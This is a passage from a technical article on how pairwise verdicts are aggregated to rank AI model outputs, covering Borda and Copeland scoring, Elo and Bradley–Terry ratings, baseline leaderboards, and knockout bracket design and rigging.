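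Siththaranjan and colleagues also give an example where Borda ranks the output with the highest average value second. Output X is worth 10 in 60% of contexts and nothing in the rest. Output Y is worth 3 in 90% of contexts and 1 in the rest, and output Z is always worth 2. X wins a 0.6 share of comparisons against each of the others, and Y wins a 0.9 share against Z. X is the Condorcet winner and has the highest average value, at 6 against 2.8 for Y. But Y's Borda score is 1.3 and X's is 1.2, so the reward model scores Y higher.

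Copeland scoring would choose X, but it isn't a general solution. In another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, most users of a college admissions chatbot come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, while the few who need the grant would benefit greatly from hearing about it. With only two outputs, Borda and Copeland both choose the one the majority prefers, which omits the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average value from comparisons alone, because a comparison records only which output is better, not by how much.

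They also trained reward models on real human verdicts about helpfulness, harmlessness, or both mixed together. They then measured how often each model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. The rates were 52.4% for helpfulness, 3.7% for harmlessness and 25.1% for the mixture. This fits the theory, but many other ways of combining these conflicting criteria would also give a rate between the other two.

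A table of win shares also doesn't show who holds which preferences. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) describes two groups of voters with different rankings of six models but identical pairwise results. Bradley–Terry, Borda and Copeland therefore each produce the same ranking of the models for both groups. In the simplest case, a table in which every share is 0.5 could come from one indifferent judge or from two judges with opposite rankings. Offering people a choice between the outputs would help only in the second case.

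## How do Elo ratings and baseline comparisons depend on who is compared with whom?

The results in the previous section mostly assume that the judge compares every pair of candidates equally often, but leaderboards seldom work that way. New models join late, some models play far more games than others, and some benchmarks compare every model with one fixed opponent. When the win shares don't fit a single set of strengths, the ratings depend on the schedule, meaning how often each pair is compared. In the four-candidate example, changing only the schedule can put any candidate first.

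### The order of the games

Suppose A and B have Elo ratings R_A and R_B. A's expected score against B is

E_A = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

and after the game A's rating becomes

R_A + K(S_A − E_A)

where S_A is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The constant K, often 32, sets how far one game can move a rating.

The table follows three candidates through a cycle of three games, with K = 32.

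| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1500.0 | 1500.0 | 1500.0 |
| A beats B | 1516.0 | 1484.0 | 1500.0 |
| B beats C | 1516.0 | 1500.7 | 1483.3 |
| C beats A | 1498.5 | 1500.7 | 1500.8 |

A leads after the first game but ends last, even though each candidate has one win and one loss. A gained 16 points for beating B, which had the same rating, then lost 17.5 to C, which had a lower rating by then. In all six possible orders of the three games, the winner of the final game finishes first and the loser finishes last. A Bradley–Terry fit uses all the results at once, so it gives the three candidates equal ratings whatever the order of the games.

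The gaps here are tiny, but recent games keep moving the ratings, however many have been played. If all the candidates are equally good, the gap between any two ratings keeps fluctuating, with a variance of about (400/ln 10)K. The standard deviation is 75 points for K = 32, enough to make an even match look like 61–39, and 26 points for K = 4. But a small K also makes ratings slow to leave their starting values. A candidate needs about 170 games to cover 63% of the distance to its long-run rating with K = 4, compared with about 22 with K = 32.

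Some recent evaluations still update ratings game by game. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which asks people to compare spoken replies from AI models, uses K = 4. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) rates 229 acts by having a model choose between two at a time, and each act gets about 15 comparisons. Even with K = 32, 15 comparisons would move a rating only about halfway from its starting value to the value where it would settle.

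### The effect of uneven pairing

Averaging ratings over many random game orders, or shrinking K as games accumulate, removes the effect of order, but the effect of uneven pairing remains however many games are played.

Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, treat each Elo update as a small step towards the Bradley–Terry strengths that best fit the games played. With enough games and small enough steps, the ratings settle at those strengths. If every pair is equally likely to meet, the ratings rank competitors by average win rate, which is the Borda order. Otherwise, the best fit depends on which games are scheduled.

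In a tournament with only A, B and C from the running example, A's win share is 0.55 against B, B's is 0.55 against C, and C's is 0.95 against A. If A plays B nine times and B plays C nine times for every game between C and A, then A wins 9 × 0.55 + 0.05 = 5 of its 10 games on average, B wins 9 of 18, and C wins 5 of 10. Since each wins half its games, all three have the same long-run rating. If C and A meet less often than this, the ratings from highest to lowest are A, B, C, and if they meet more often, the order reverses.

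Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, work out the general case. Let Q_ij be the proportion of games in which i meets j, and P_ij the probability that i wins. They define the final ratings as the point where no rating is expected to change, which requires

Σ_j Q_ij P_ij = Σ_j Q_ij p_ij

for every candidate i, where p_ij is the win probability that the ratings predict. So each candidate's predicted number of wins must equal its expected number on that schedule. They prove that exactly one set of final ratings satisfies this, up to adding a constant to all of them, as long as the schedule links all the candidates directly or through others.

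They define the Elotope as the set of all final ratings that different schedules can produce. To show that it can contain more than one point, they use schedules without loops, in which only one path of games connects any two candidates. The rating gap between two candidates is then the sum of the gaps along that path. Suppose A beats B and B beats C with a win share of 0.55, worth 35 Elo points, while C beats A with a win share of 0.95, worth 512. If A meets C directly and B meets only one of them, A ends 512 points below C. If A and C both meet only B, A ends 35 + 35 = 70 points above C. Other schedules for these three candidates give a gap between these two values.

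The Elotope shrinks to a single point only if every path between any two candidates gives the same total, which means that the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly. This can fail even when there are no cycles. In one of the paper's examples, three players choose between rock and scissors, playing rock 75%, 50% and 25% of the time, and a coin toss settles ties. The first player beats the second, and the second beats the third, with probability 0.625, while the first beats the third with probability 0.75. The gap between the first and third players is 191 points if they meet directly and 177 if each plays only the second, a range of about 13 points, compared with about 580 for A and C.

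Even without a cycle, the schedule of comparisons can reverse the order of candidates in a ranking. Tang and colleagues warn that this can happen even under strong stochastic transitivity, where the better of two candidates does at least as well against every opponent. The four candidates below satisfy that condition, with W the best and Z the worst.

| | against X | against Y | against Z |
|---|---|---|---|
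| W | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| X | – | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Y | – | – | 0.60 |

Suppose the only games are W against Y, Y against Z, and X against Z. With Z's rating set at 0, Y is rated 70, W 141 and X 382. X ends 241 points above W, even though W beats X head to head and does at least as well as X against all the others.

Pairing players equally often prevents that error, but the ratings can still place a player below one it usually beats. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) describes three players. The first narrowly beats the other two, and the second beats the third heavily. If the first wins 55% of its games against each of the others, Elo ranks the second player first whenever the second wins more than 65% of its games against the third. Elo then fails to choose the Condorcet winner, the player that beats each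 of the others, which is a familiar failure of the Borda count.

*Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (Vadori and Savani, 2023) proves that Elo keeps a transitive order if the margins are small and similar enough. When n candidates are paired evenly, the Borda equivalence gives a simple version of this condition: the largest margin must be less than n/(n − 2) times the smallest. This limit is 3 with three candidates but only 1.11 with 20, so few leaderboards would meet the condition.

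### Which rating method do leaderboards use?

Many ratings labelled "Elo", including LMArena's, are now Bradley–Terry strengths on the Elo scale, so the order of the games doesn't affect them. *The Token Games* (2026), in which models set each other puzzles, and *CodeClash* (2025), in which they compete at software engineering, report "Elo" ratings based on the Bradley–Terry model. When *CodeClash* resampled its results, more than 98% of model pairs kept the same order.

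*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared four rating methods on human votes: Elo, Bradley–Terry, Glicko, which attaches an uncertainty to each rating, and a Markov chain method. In the Markov chain method, imaginary walkers move between models, usually towards the winner of a match, and the models are ranked by how often the walkers visit them. One dataset, from Chatbot Arena, had 244,978 votes on 57 models, with between 954 and 30,416 matches per model. The other, SLAM, had 2,858 votes on 11 models that all played a similar number of matches.

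The first two columns of results show how often the final ranking put three models in the order i, j, k when most votes favoured i over j and j over k. A cycle contains three such chains, and a ranking can keep only one. The last two columns show how closely each method predicted win counts in a held-out quarter of the votes, where 1 is perfect.

| | Order kept, Arena | Order kept, SLAM | Prediction, Arena | Prediction, SLAM |
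|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Elo's accuracy also varied most when Daynauth and colleagues changed each method's settings. They advise against using Elo to rank language models and recommend Glicko for large datasets with uneven pairing and Bradley–Terry for other datasets.

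The case for Glicko over Bradley–Terry is weak. Daynauth and colleagues attribute Bradley–Terry's low prediction score on Arena to uneven pairing, which they think makes it overrate strong models such as GPT-4-Turbo. But fitted Bradley–Terry ratings reproduce each model's total number of wins however the models were paired, so they shouldn't greatly overrate a model on a random quarter of the same votes. Ties could explain the low score, because the paper describes Elo as counting a tie as half a win and the Bradley–Terry fit as using only wins.

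Some of the evidence against Elo is also puzzling. With K = 25, Daynauth and colleagues did two runs, each over 10,000 random orderings of the SLAM votes, and two models swapped places between the runs. Each model's score changed by at least 12 points. If they had restarted Elo for each ordering and averaged the final ratings, the standard error would have been about half a point. The swap therefore suggests that they used a different procedure, not that averaging fails. Still, there is little reason to average thousands of Elo runs when a single Bradley–Terry fit doesn't depend on order.

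Bradley–Terry fits still depend on which models are paired. *MTalk-Bench* pairs models with similar ratings, and *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* uses current ratings to choose most of its pairs. Earlier verdicts therefore affect later pairings as well as the ratings. The theorem of Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan assumes a fixed schedule, so it doesn't guarantee that such ratings converge.

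### One fixed opponent

The most uneven schedule compares every candidate only with a single baseline. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two widely used benchmarks, rank models this way. This schedule needs only one match-up per model, but the ranking depends entirely on how each model does against the baseline.

The table shows what this does in the four-candidate example. Each rating is relative to the baseline, which has a rating of 0.

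| Baseline | A | B | C | D | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −35 | +512 | −35 | C, A, then B and D tied |
| B | +35 | 0 | −35 | −35 | A, B, then C and D tied |
| C | −512 | +35 | 0 | +35 | B and D tied, C, A |
| D | +35 | +35 | −35 | 0 | A and B tied, D, C |

C ranks first when A is the baseline and last when D is the baseline. A ranks first when B is the baseline and last when C is the baseline.

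Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models 20 times, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and a different one of the models as the baseline each time. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% of the models held the same position in any two rankings.

They then replaced the baseline with a round-robin and compared the results with human preferences on Chatbot Arena. The first two rows of the table use raw verdicts, and the last two use verdicts adjusted for the judge's preference for longer answers.

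| | Spearman correlation | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 81.4% | 63.2% |
| Round-robin | 85.4% | 68.4% |
| Baseline, adjusted for length | 95.0% | 82.1% |
| Round-robin, adjusted for length | 96.4% | 86.3% |

Twenty models form 190 pairs. Based on Kendall's τ, the length-adjusted baseline ranking disagrees with the human ranking on 17 of them, and the round-robin ranking disagrees on 13. Adjusting for length had a much larger effect, reducing the baseline's disagreements from 35 to 17. A leaderboard that can make only one of these changes would therefore do better to adjust for length, at least with this judge.

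A full round-robin of 20 models takes 190 match-ups, each covering all 805 instructions. To reduce the cost, Xu and colleagues propose a scheme called Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM), which adds models to the ranking one at a time:

1. The new model plays a randomly chosen model that is already in the ranking.
2. A Bradley–Terry fit estimates its strength from all the results so far.
3. It plays the model closest to it in estimated strength that it hasn't already met, and the fit is updated.
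4. Step 3 repeats until the new model has played about log₂ M match-ups, where M is the number of models already ranked.

Ranking 20 models this way takes 65 match-ups, about a third as many as the round-robin. Xu and colleagues repeatedly drew random groups of models and found that SWIM agreed with the human ranking almost as well as the round-robin did. Both did better than the baseline at every group size.

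SWIM still pairs candidates unevenly, so it can't be as robust to cycles as a round-robin. In the four-candidate example, if C joins after A and B have played, it plays only one of them before it gets a rating. C enters 512 points above A if it is paired with A, but 70 points below A if it is paired with B. SWIM worked well for Xu and colleagues partly because the averaged verdicts on their 20 models contained no strict cycles.

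### How much of the instability comes from cycles?

Cycles also can't explain why the rankings in Xu and colleagues' study changed with the baseline, because there were no strict ones. The remaining causes are sampling noise and margins that don't add up as Bradley–Terry requires.

Xu and colleagues give an example in which the gap between two models depends on the baseline. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. The Bradley–Terry model therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would also win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. The two GPT models are tied when compared directly, but GPT-4-Turbo is 33 Elo points ahead when both are compared with Claude 3 Opus.

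Noise could produce many of the changes in position. On the original AlpacaEval leaderboard, 8 of the 19 gaps between neighbouring models in the group were one percentage point or less, and with 805 instructions the sampling error of such a gap is roughly one to two points. Keeping the same position in all 20 rankings is also a demanding test, because two neighbours both fail if they swap places in just one.

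Noise can also make margins look inconsistent. Xu and colleagues used SNTD, described earlier, to measure how far the 20 models' win rates departed from Bradley–Terry. The average fell from 0.00054 with one reading of each comparison to 0.00040 with four, so the extra readings removed about a quarter of the deviation. For evenly matched models, 0.00040 corresponds to a difference of two to three percentage points between the predicted and actual win rates. The choice of 805 instructions could by itself produce a typical difference of up to 1.8 points, so noise may account for a large part of the remaining deviation, though probably not all of it.

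Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* that the baseline also matters because some baselines provide little information. They had five judges compare every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard, then checked how closely the ranking from each possible baseline matched the round-robin ranking. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Kendall's τ between the two rankings ranged from 0.957 with Gemma 3 27B as the baseline (5 of 231 model pairs in a different order) to 0.818 with o3 (21 pairs).

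The strongest and weakest models made the worst baselines. OpenAI's o3 was the best of the 22 models and beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts give little help in ranking the others. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative about two models if the two get different verdicts against the baseline. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the baseline and 61% with o3 Mini. Differences in this share, which is calculated without reference to cycles, explained 59% of the variation in how well the baselines reproduced the round-robin.

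Uninformative prompts also increase the number of prompts needed. If one model does better than another on 55% of the informative prompts, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs 617 informative prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At o3's rate of informative prompts, that takes 1,372 prompts, nearly twice as many as Arena-Hard contains. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a baseline of middling strength. They also advise comparing every pair when there are only three models, since that takes no more comparisons than using an outside baseline.

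A larger sample would help separate noise from a real inconsistency in the margins, because only the noise shrinks as prompts are added. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the average baseline's agreement with human rankings was nearly as high as the round-robin's at about 600 prompts. With o3 as the baseline, agreement was still well below the round-robin's at 750. This gap may reflect a lasting bias, but noise could still explain it because o3 has a low share of informative prompts.

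A round-robin can recover the judge's overall preferences accurately without bringing them much closer to human ones. The round-robin's τ with the human ranking was only 0.495. Six of the 22 baselines did better, with Qwen3 32B reaching 0.581, though some of them may have done so by luck.

Human votes on Chatbot Arena also show little sign of strong cycles. Tang and colleagues tested about 1.5 million votes on 129 models and rejected the Bradley–Terry model (p = 0.001), but with so many votes even a small misfit can be statistically significant. They also compared Elo with two methods that can represent cycles. One gives each model several numbers instead of one, and the other tracks each pair's win rate separately. Neither predicted the next vote better than Elo, which had an average loss of 0.6607, compared with 0.6611 and 0.6619 for the other two (lower is better). Both methods beat Elo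 on games between 27 deck types in the card game Hearthstone, so they can help when the data contain enough cyclic structure.

On leaderboards that average over hundreds of prompts, a change in rank is more likely to reflect closely matched models or a poor baseline than a strict cycle. Best-of-n selection has no such averaging to remove cycles. A single baseline is also a poor choice there because, with one verdict per output and no ties, it can only divide the outputs into those that beat it and those that don't.

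### How copies change the winner

Even if every pair is compared equally often, the result depends on which candidates are included. In the four-candidate example, C wins under Borda scoring. Suppose the comparison also includes four near-copies of D, each with the same win shares as D against the other candidates and 0.5 against D and one another. C wins 0.45 of its verdicts against each copy, while B wins 0.55 of its own.

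| | C | B | A | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 1.85 | 1.55 | 1.15 | 1.45 |
| Added by four copies of D | 1.80 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.00 |
| New score | 3.65 | 3.75 | 3.35 | 3.45 |

B overtakes C and wins, although no verdict between the original candidates has changed. Bradley–Terry would also choose B. With three copies, B and C would tie.

Removing a candidate can have an even larger effect. A has the lowest Borda score in the original field, and without it B scores 1.10, D scores 1.00 and C scores 0.90. C falls from first to last because its 0.95 win share against A no longer counts.

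Fleisig and colleagues found the same weakness in leaderboard data, where adding models or copies of models can change how the others rank.

Adding copies of an output can also change the winner under Copeland scoring. In the original field, A and B tie for first with two wins each. If we add three exact copies of A, C wins with a score of 4 because it beats A and all three copies. A scores only 3.5, from wins over B and D and half a point for each tie with a copy.

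Best-of-n selection can easily produce near-copies, because a model often gives the same solution several times with small changes in wording. Under any of these scoring rules, an output that beats the most common solution gets credit for that win repeatedly.

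## Who can win a knockout, and how much depends on the bracket?

If the majority favourite wins every match, A wins the example's four-candidate knockout in two of the three possible brackets, and B wins in the third. C can't win in any of them, even though it wins a round-robin under Borda or Bradley–Terry scoring. But if a single random verdict decides each match, C is the most likely winner.

### When the favourite wins every match

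If the majority verdict decides every match and there are no ties, the winner always comes from the top cycle. Members of the top cycle beat everyone outside it, so only another member can knock one out. Whenever a member goes out, the member that beat it stays in, so the last candidate left must belong to the top cycle.

In a balanced bracket of n candidates, where n is a power of two, every candidate has to win log₂ n matches to take the title. Each match is against a different opponent, so the winner must beat at least log₂ n others. That is two in a field of four, three in a field of eight and four in a field of 16.

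A player can be in the top cycle and still be unable to win a balanced knockout under any bracket. *Who Can Win a Single-Elimination Tournament?* (Kim, Suksompong and Vassilevska Williams, 2015) describes a field in which the stronger player always wins, except that the weakest player beats the strongest. That upset puts everyone in the top cycle, but the weakest player can beat only one opponent, and winning a balanced knockout of four or more players takes at least two wins.

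The example has three balanced brackets:

| First-round matches | First-round winners | Final |
|---|---|---|
| A–B and C–D | A and D | A beats D |
| A–D and B–C | A and B | A beats B |
| A–C and B–D | C and B | B beats C |

C and D each beat only one opponent, so neither can win the two matches it needs. C's 0.95 win share against A counts as just one win, because a knockout decided by majorities, like Copeland scoring, ignores margins.

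The number of possible brackets grows quickly, from 315 for eight candidates to more than 638 million for 16. *Fixing a Balanced Knockout Tournament* (Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues, 2014) gives the formula as n!/2^(n − 1), where n is the number of candidates.

### When the current best meets each newcomer

A program that generates outputs one at a time and keeps the best so far is also running a knockout. The first two outputs meet, the winner meets the third, and so on. *Tournament design* (Devriesere, Csató and Goossens, 2024) calls this shape a "caterpillar", the most unbalanced bracket possible. The last output to enter needs only one win, so the log₂ n requirement does not apply.

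In this sequential format, any member of the top cycle can win under some order. Miller, Grofman and Feld note in *Structure of the Banks set* that when there is no Condorcet winner, a single cycle runs through all the members of the top cycle and no other outputs. A chosen member wins if the outputs outside the top cycle enter first and the members then enter in reverse cycle order, ending with the chosen one. This works because each member that enters beats the current champion.

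The top cycle in the example contains all four candidates, so each of them can win:

| Winner | Order of entry | Results |
|---|---|---|
| A | C, D, B, A | D beats C, B beats D, A beats B |
| B | A, C, D, B | C beats A, D beats C, B beats D |
| C | D, B, A, C | B beats D, A beats B, C beats A |
| D | B, A, C, D | A beats B, C beats A, D beats C |

Of the 24 possible orders, A wins under ten, B and C under six each, and D under two. A and C win whenever they enter last. Entering first is the worst position. *On the Complexity of the Two-Stage Majoritarian Rule* (2023) states that the first candidate wins if and only if it is the Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every other candidate. The same applies to the second candidate, and the example has no Condorcet winner, so one of the last two to enter always wins.

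Parliaments use this format to choose between versions of a bill. In the amendment procedure, members vote between two versions, then between the winner and the next version on the agenda, and so on. Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2015) report in *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* that the chambers using it include those of Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the US Congress. They credit Miller (1977), in *Graph-Theoretical Approaches to the Theory of Voting*, with the theorem that a version can win under some agenda exactly when it belongs to the top cycle.

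The theorem assumes sincere voting, meaning that members choose the version they prefer at each step without thinking about later votes. Legislators may not vote this way, but a model judge given only two outputs has no later vote to consider. If voters look ahead, the possible winners can shrink to a smaller group called the Banks set. In the example, the Banks set would exclude D, because D beats only C, and B beats both C and D.

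Someone who controls the agenda can exploit sincere voters. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) credits McKelvey with pointing this out in 1976, and extends the analysis to an agenda-setter who picks each proposal after seeing the previous vote. The same exploitation is possible when software chooses the next challenger based on the current champion.

The choice of bracket can change the winner only if the preferences contain a cycle. Bredereck and colleagues rarely found agendas that would change the outcome in real voting data. The theorem predicts this if most of those votes had a Condorcet winner.

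### When one verdict decides each match

Now suppose that a single random verdict decides each match, and that a candidate's chance of winning a match is its win share against that opponent in the example. C and D can now win the knockout, because a candidate no longer needs a majority to advance. The table gives each candidate's chance of winning the knockout.

| First-round matches | A | B | C | D |
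|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and C–D | 18% | 25% | 33% | 25% |
| A–D and B–C | 18% | 27% | 33% | 22% |
| A–C and B–D | 3% | 30% | 43% | 25% |
| Average | 13% | 27% | 36% | 24% |

C is the most likely winner under every bracket, including the two that A wins when a majority decides each match. C's matches against B and D are close to even, and it almost always beats A.

On average, the candidates finish in the same order as their Borda scores, and there is a reason for this. If b is a candidate's Borda score, its average win share against the other three is b/3. When all the shares are near one half, its chance of winning two matches in a row against randomly drawn opponents is about

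b/3 − 1/4

This gives 37% for C, 27% for B, 23% for D and 13% for A. All four are within a percentage point of the exact figures, even though C's share against A is far from one half. A randomly drawn knockout with one verdict per match is therefore roughly a lottery weighted by Borda score.

Developers might try to reduce the luck by deciding each match on the majority of several verdicts. If the verdicts are independent, the chances change as follows, averaged over the three brackets:

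| Verdicts per match | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 27% | 36% | 24% |
| 11 | 17% | 31% | 31% | 21% |
| 75 | 35% | 35% | 17% | 12% |
| 301 | 59% | 34% | 4% | 3% |
| Unlimited | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% |

As the number of verdicts per match increases, the most likely winner changes from C to B at about 11 verdicts and from B to A at about 75. With one verdict, C benefits from beating A by a large margin. Repetition makes each match more reliable until even a small majority is almost certain to win, so the size of the margin no longer matters. A developer who adds verdicts only to make the result more accurate may therefore select a different output.

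This doesn't happen when the judge's verdicts fit the Bradley–Terry model. Adler, Cao and colleagues prove in *Random Knockout Tournaments* (2016) that under this model, with a random draw, a stronger candidate is always at least as likely to win as a weaker one. The strongest candidate is therefore the most likely winner with one verdict per match, and it is certain to win with unlimited verdicts per match.

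The order of entry matters more in the sequential format than the bracket does in a balanced knockout. With one verdict per match, C's chance of winning the sequential format is 19% if it plays in the opening match and 72.5% if it enters last, straight after A. Across the balanced brackets, its chance ranges only from 33% to 43%.

Late entrants have an advantage even when there is no cycle. If eight equally good outputs enter one at a time and every verdict is a coin flip, the last to enter wins half the time, and the first two each win one time in 128. In a balanced bracket, each output would win one time in eight. A program that keeps the best output so far therefore favours the last one it generates when the judge can't tell the outputs apart.

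### Choosing a bracket to favour one candidate

In 2009, Vu, Altman and Shoham began the study of how an organiser could rig a knockout by choosing its bracket. In the general version of their problem, the organiser knows each player's chance of beating every other player and looks for the bracket that gives the organiser's preferred player the best chance of winning.

Later work mostly concerns a simpler case, in which the bracket is balanced, the number of players is a power of two, any two players can meet, and the organiser knows for certain who would win each match. For this case, Vassilevska Williams (2010), in *Fixing a Tournament*, gives three conditions, any one of which guarantees that player x can win under some bracket:

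- No player that beats x has more wins than x, counting every possible pairing.
- x beats at least n/2 players and is a king, which means that every player that beats x loses to someone x beats.
- Every player that beats x loses to at least log₂ n of the players that x beats.

A Copeland winner always meets the first condition, because no player has more wins. A and B tie for first under Copeland scoring in the example, so each can win a bracket. Players with fewer wins can sometimes meet the first condition too, since x may need to beat only about a third of the field.

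The requirement that a king have at least n/2 wins can't be lowered. C is a king, because A beats both of the candidates that beat C, but C has only one win, one fewer than n/2, and can't win under any bracket. Vassilevska Williams proves the limit with a larger version of the same pattern, in which x beats n/2 − 1 players and only one of them, y, can beat the n/2 players that beat x. For x to win, y would have to eliminate all n/2 of those players, either by beating them or by beating whoever had beaten them. Those players and y fill more than half the bracket, but y can emerge from at most half of it before meeting x.

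The proofs also show how to build a winning bracket. In each round, the organiser uses players that x beats to knock out as many of x's dangerous opponents as possible, and pairs x with one of the remaining players it beats. In the example, A wins the two brackets in which C meets either B or D in the first round and A plays the other.

Organisers may have even more power when results are noisy. Suppose n players have a true ranking, but each lower-ranked player beats each higher-ranked one with probability q, and the organiser sees all these results before drawing the bracket. Vassilevska Williams proves that when n is large and q is above 4√(log₂ n/n), every player, including the weakest, can probably win under some bracket. Kim and colleagues lower this threshold to 64 ln n/n.

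But these theorems don't apply to small fields. With fewer than 1,024 players, both formulas give error rates above one half, which would make the ranking meaningless. The theorems therefore can't show that each of 16 outputs has a bracket it would win.

The organiser must also know the results in advance. Vassilevska Williams points out that if the bracket is set before the results are known, the weakest player has to beat a stronger player in every round. The probability of that is q^(log₂ n), where n is the number of players and q is the error rate, the chance that the weaker player wins a match. With 1,024 players and an error rate of 45%, it is about 1 in 2,900.

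Finding a winning bracket can be hard even when the organiser knows every result. Aziz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a given player has a winning bracket is NP-complete, again assuming a balanced bracket, fixed results and no forbidden pairings. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case, and when match results are uncertain, such an algorithm cannot even guarantee getting within a fixed factor of the player's best possible chance of winning.

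This hardness result offers little protection against rigging in practice, because it concerns the worst case as the field grows. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Tournament*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) cite exact algorithms whose running time roughly doubles with each extra player. For 16 outputs, 2^16 is only 65,536, which a computer can handle easily. They also prove that the problem becomes manageable in larger fields if few players beat the favourite, or if the favourite beats few players. In the cases that Aziz and colleagues used to prove hardness, the favourite beats exactly log₂ n players, the minimum needed to win.

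The more serious obstacle for a developer is getting the majority verdict on every pair, which requires running the whole round-robin, so a knockout would no longer save any comparisons. Someone who wanted a particular output to win could more easily run several random brackets and report only one that it won.

### What random and seeded draws protect against

A random draw stops anyone from choosing the bracket, if the organiser draws it once and keeps it. It also stops the order in which a program generated the outputs from determining the pairings. The winner still depends on the bracket, though. In the example, when majorities decide the matches, a random draw gives A a two-thirds chance of winning and B a one-third chance.

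Another weakness of a random draw is that strong candidates may meet early. Suppose eight candidates have a consistent ranking and the higher-ranked one wins every match. The second best then reaches the final only if it is drawn in the opposite half of the bracket from the best, which happens four times out of seven. This matters only if you want to keep the top two.

Seeding uses a prior estimate of strength to keep the strongest candidates apart. The top two seeds can't meet before the final, and the top four can't meet before the semi-finals. It works well if the estimate is right, but it restricts the organiser less than it might seem to.

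*Fixing Knockout Tournaments With Seeds* (Manurangsi and Suksompong, 2022) shows that seeding can block a player who would otherwise have a winning bracket. Suppose x beats everyone except z, and only y beats z. If y and z are the top two seeds, they can't meet before the final, so z always reaches it and x can't win. Without seeds, x could win under some bracket.

But they also prove that seeding usually leaves room for manipulation in large fields with random results. Even if half of the n players are seeded, every player can probably win under some bracket, as long as each has at least a 160 ln n/n chance of winning each match. That condition can be met only with 4,096 players or more, so this theorem doesn't apply to small brackets either.

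Standard seeding of the whole field leaves the organiser only one possible bracket. With four candidates, the top seed plays the fourth and the second seed plays the third. The winner still depends on the ratings used to set the seeds. If the example's Borda scores set the seeds, C plays A and B plays D, and B wins when majorities decide the matches. If the seeds follow the order A, B, C, D, which is consistent with the Copeland scores, A plays D and B plays C, and A wins.

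## Which formats find the best candidate when verdicts are noisy?

If the candidates have a true ranking and the judge only makes random mistakes, a knockout with repeated matches can find the best of eight candidates more often than a round-robin, and with fewer verdicts. That advantage disappears if the judge makes the same mistake every time it sees a pair. Most research on the question comes from sport, where the better player may lose one day and win the next.

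### Eight candidates and a limited budget

Suppose the best of eight candidates has a 0.75 chance of winning any single verdict. To win a knockout it must win three matches, which has probability 0.75³ = 0.42. If each match is the best of three verdicts, its chance of winning a match rises to

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.84

and its chance of winning the knockout to 0.60.

In a round-robin, the result also depends on the matches between the other seven candidates. If those matches are even and a lottery settles ties for first place, the best candidate finishes first with probability 0.54. It wins all seven of its matches with probability 0.13, six with probability 0.31, five with probability 0.31 and four with probability 0.17. Its chances of finishing first with those records are 1, 0.89, 0.39 and 0.02, respectively.

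| Format | Most verdicts needed | Chance that the best candidate wins |
|---|---|---|
| Current best meets each newcomer, random order | 7 | 0.34 |
| Balanced knockout, one verdict per match | 7 | 0.42 |
| Knockout with 1, 3 and 5 verdicts per match in successive rounds | 15 | 0.57 |
| Knockout with 3 verdicts per match | 21 | 0.60 |
| Knockout with 3, 5 and 5 verdicts per match in successive rounds | 27 | 0.68 |
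| Round-robin, other matches even | 28 | 0.54 |
| Round-robin, no upsets among the other seven | 28 | 0.26 |

The round-robin does badly for the number of verdicts it uses because 21 of the 28 don't involve the best candidate. A knockout eliminates candidates as it goes, so it can use more verdicts on the remaining matches.

In the last row, the second-best candidate always beats the other six. The knockout figures don't change, but to win a round-robin the best candidate must now win all seven matches, or lose only to one of those six and win the tie-break lottery. This case is extreme, because the second best beats weak candidates more reliably than the best does, but it shows how much a round-robin depends on matches between other candidates.

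The sequential format in the first row again favours late entrants. The best output wins 75% of the time if the program generates it last, but 13% of the time if it is one of the first two.

Adler and colleagues prove that, when one strong candidate faces equal rivals and each round's draw is random, a balanced knockout gives the strong candidate the best chance of winning and a knockout with one match per round gives it the worst. With eight candidates, where the strong one has odds of 3 to 1 against each rival, the difference is small, 0.42 against 0.39. Under the Bradley–Terry model, in which i beats j with odds of v_i to v_j, they also show that the strongest candidate wins the tournament with probability at least v₁/(v₁ + … + v_n). In the eight-candidate example, the strong candidate has strength 3 and the others have strength 1, so this lower bound is 0.30.

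### What simulations of sport show

Devriesere and colleagues use "efficacy" for a format's ability to recover the whole ranking and "effectivity" for its ability to find the best player. Best-of-n selection needs only effectivity, whereas a leaderboard needs efficacy.

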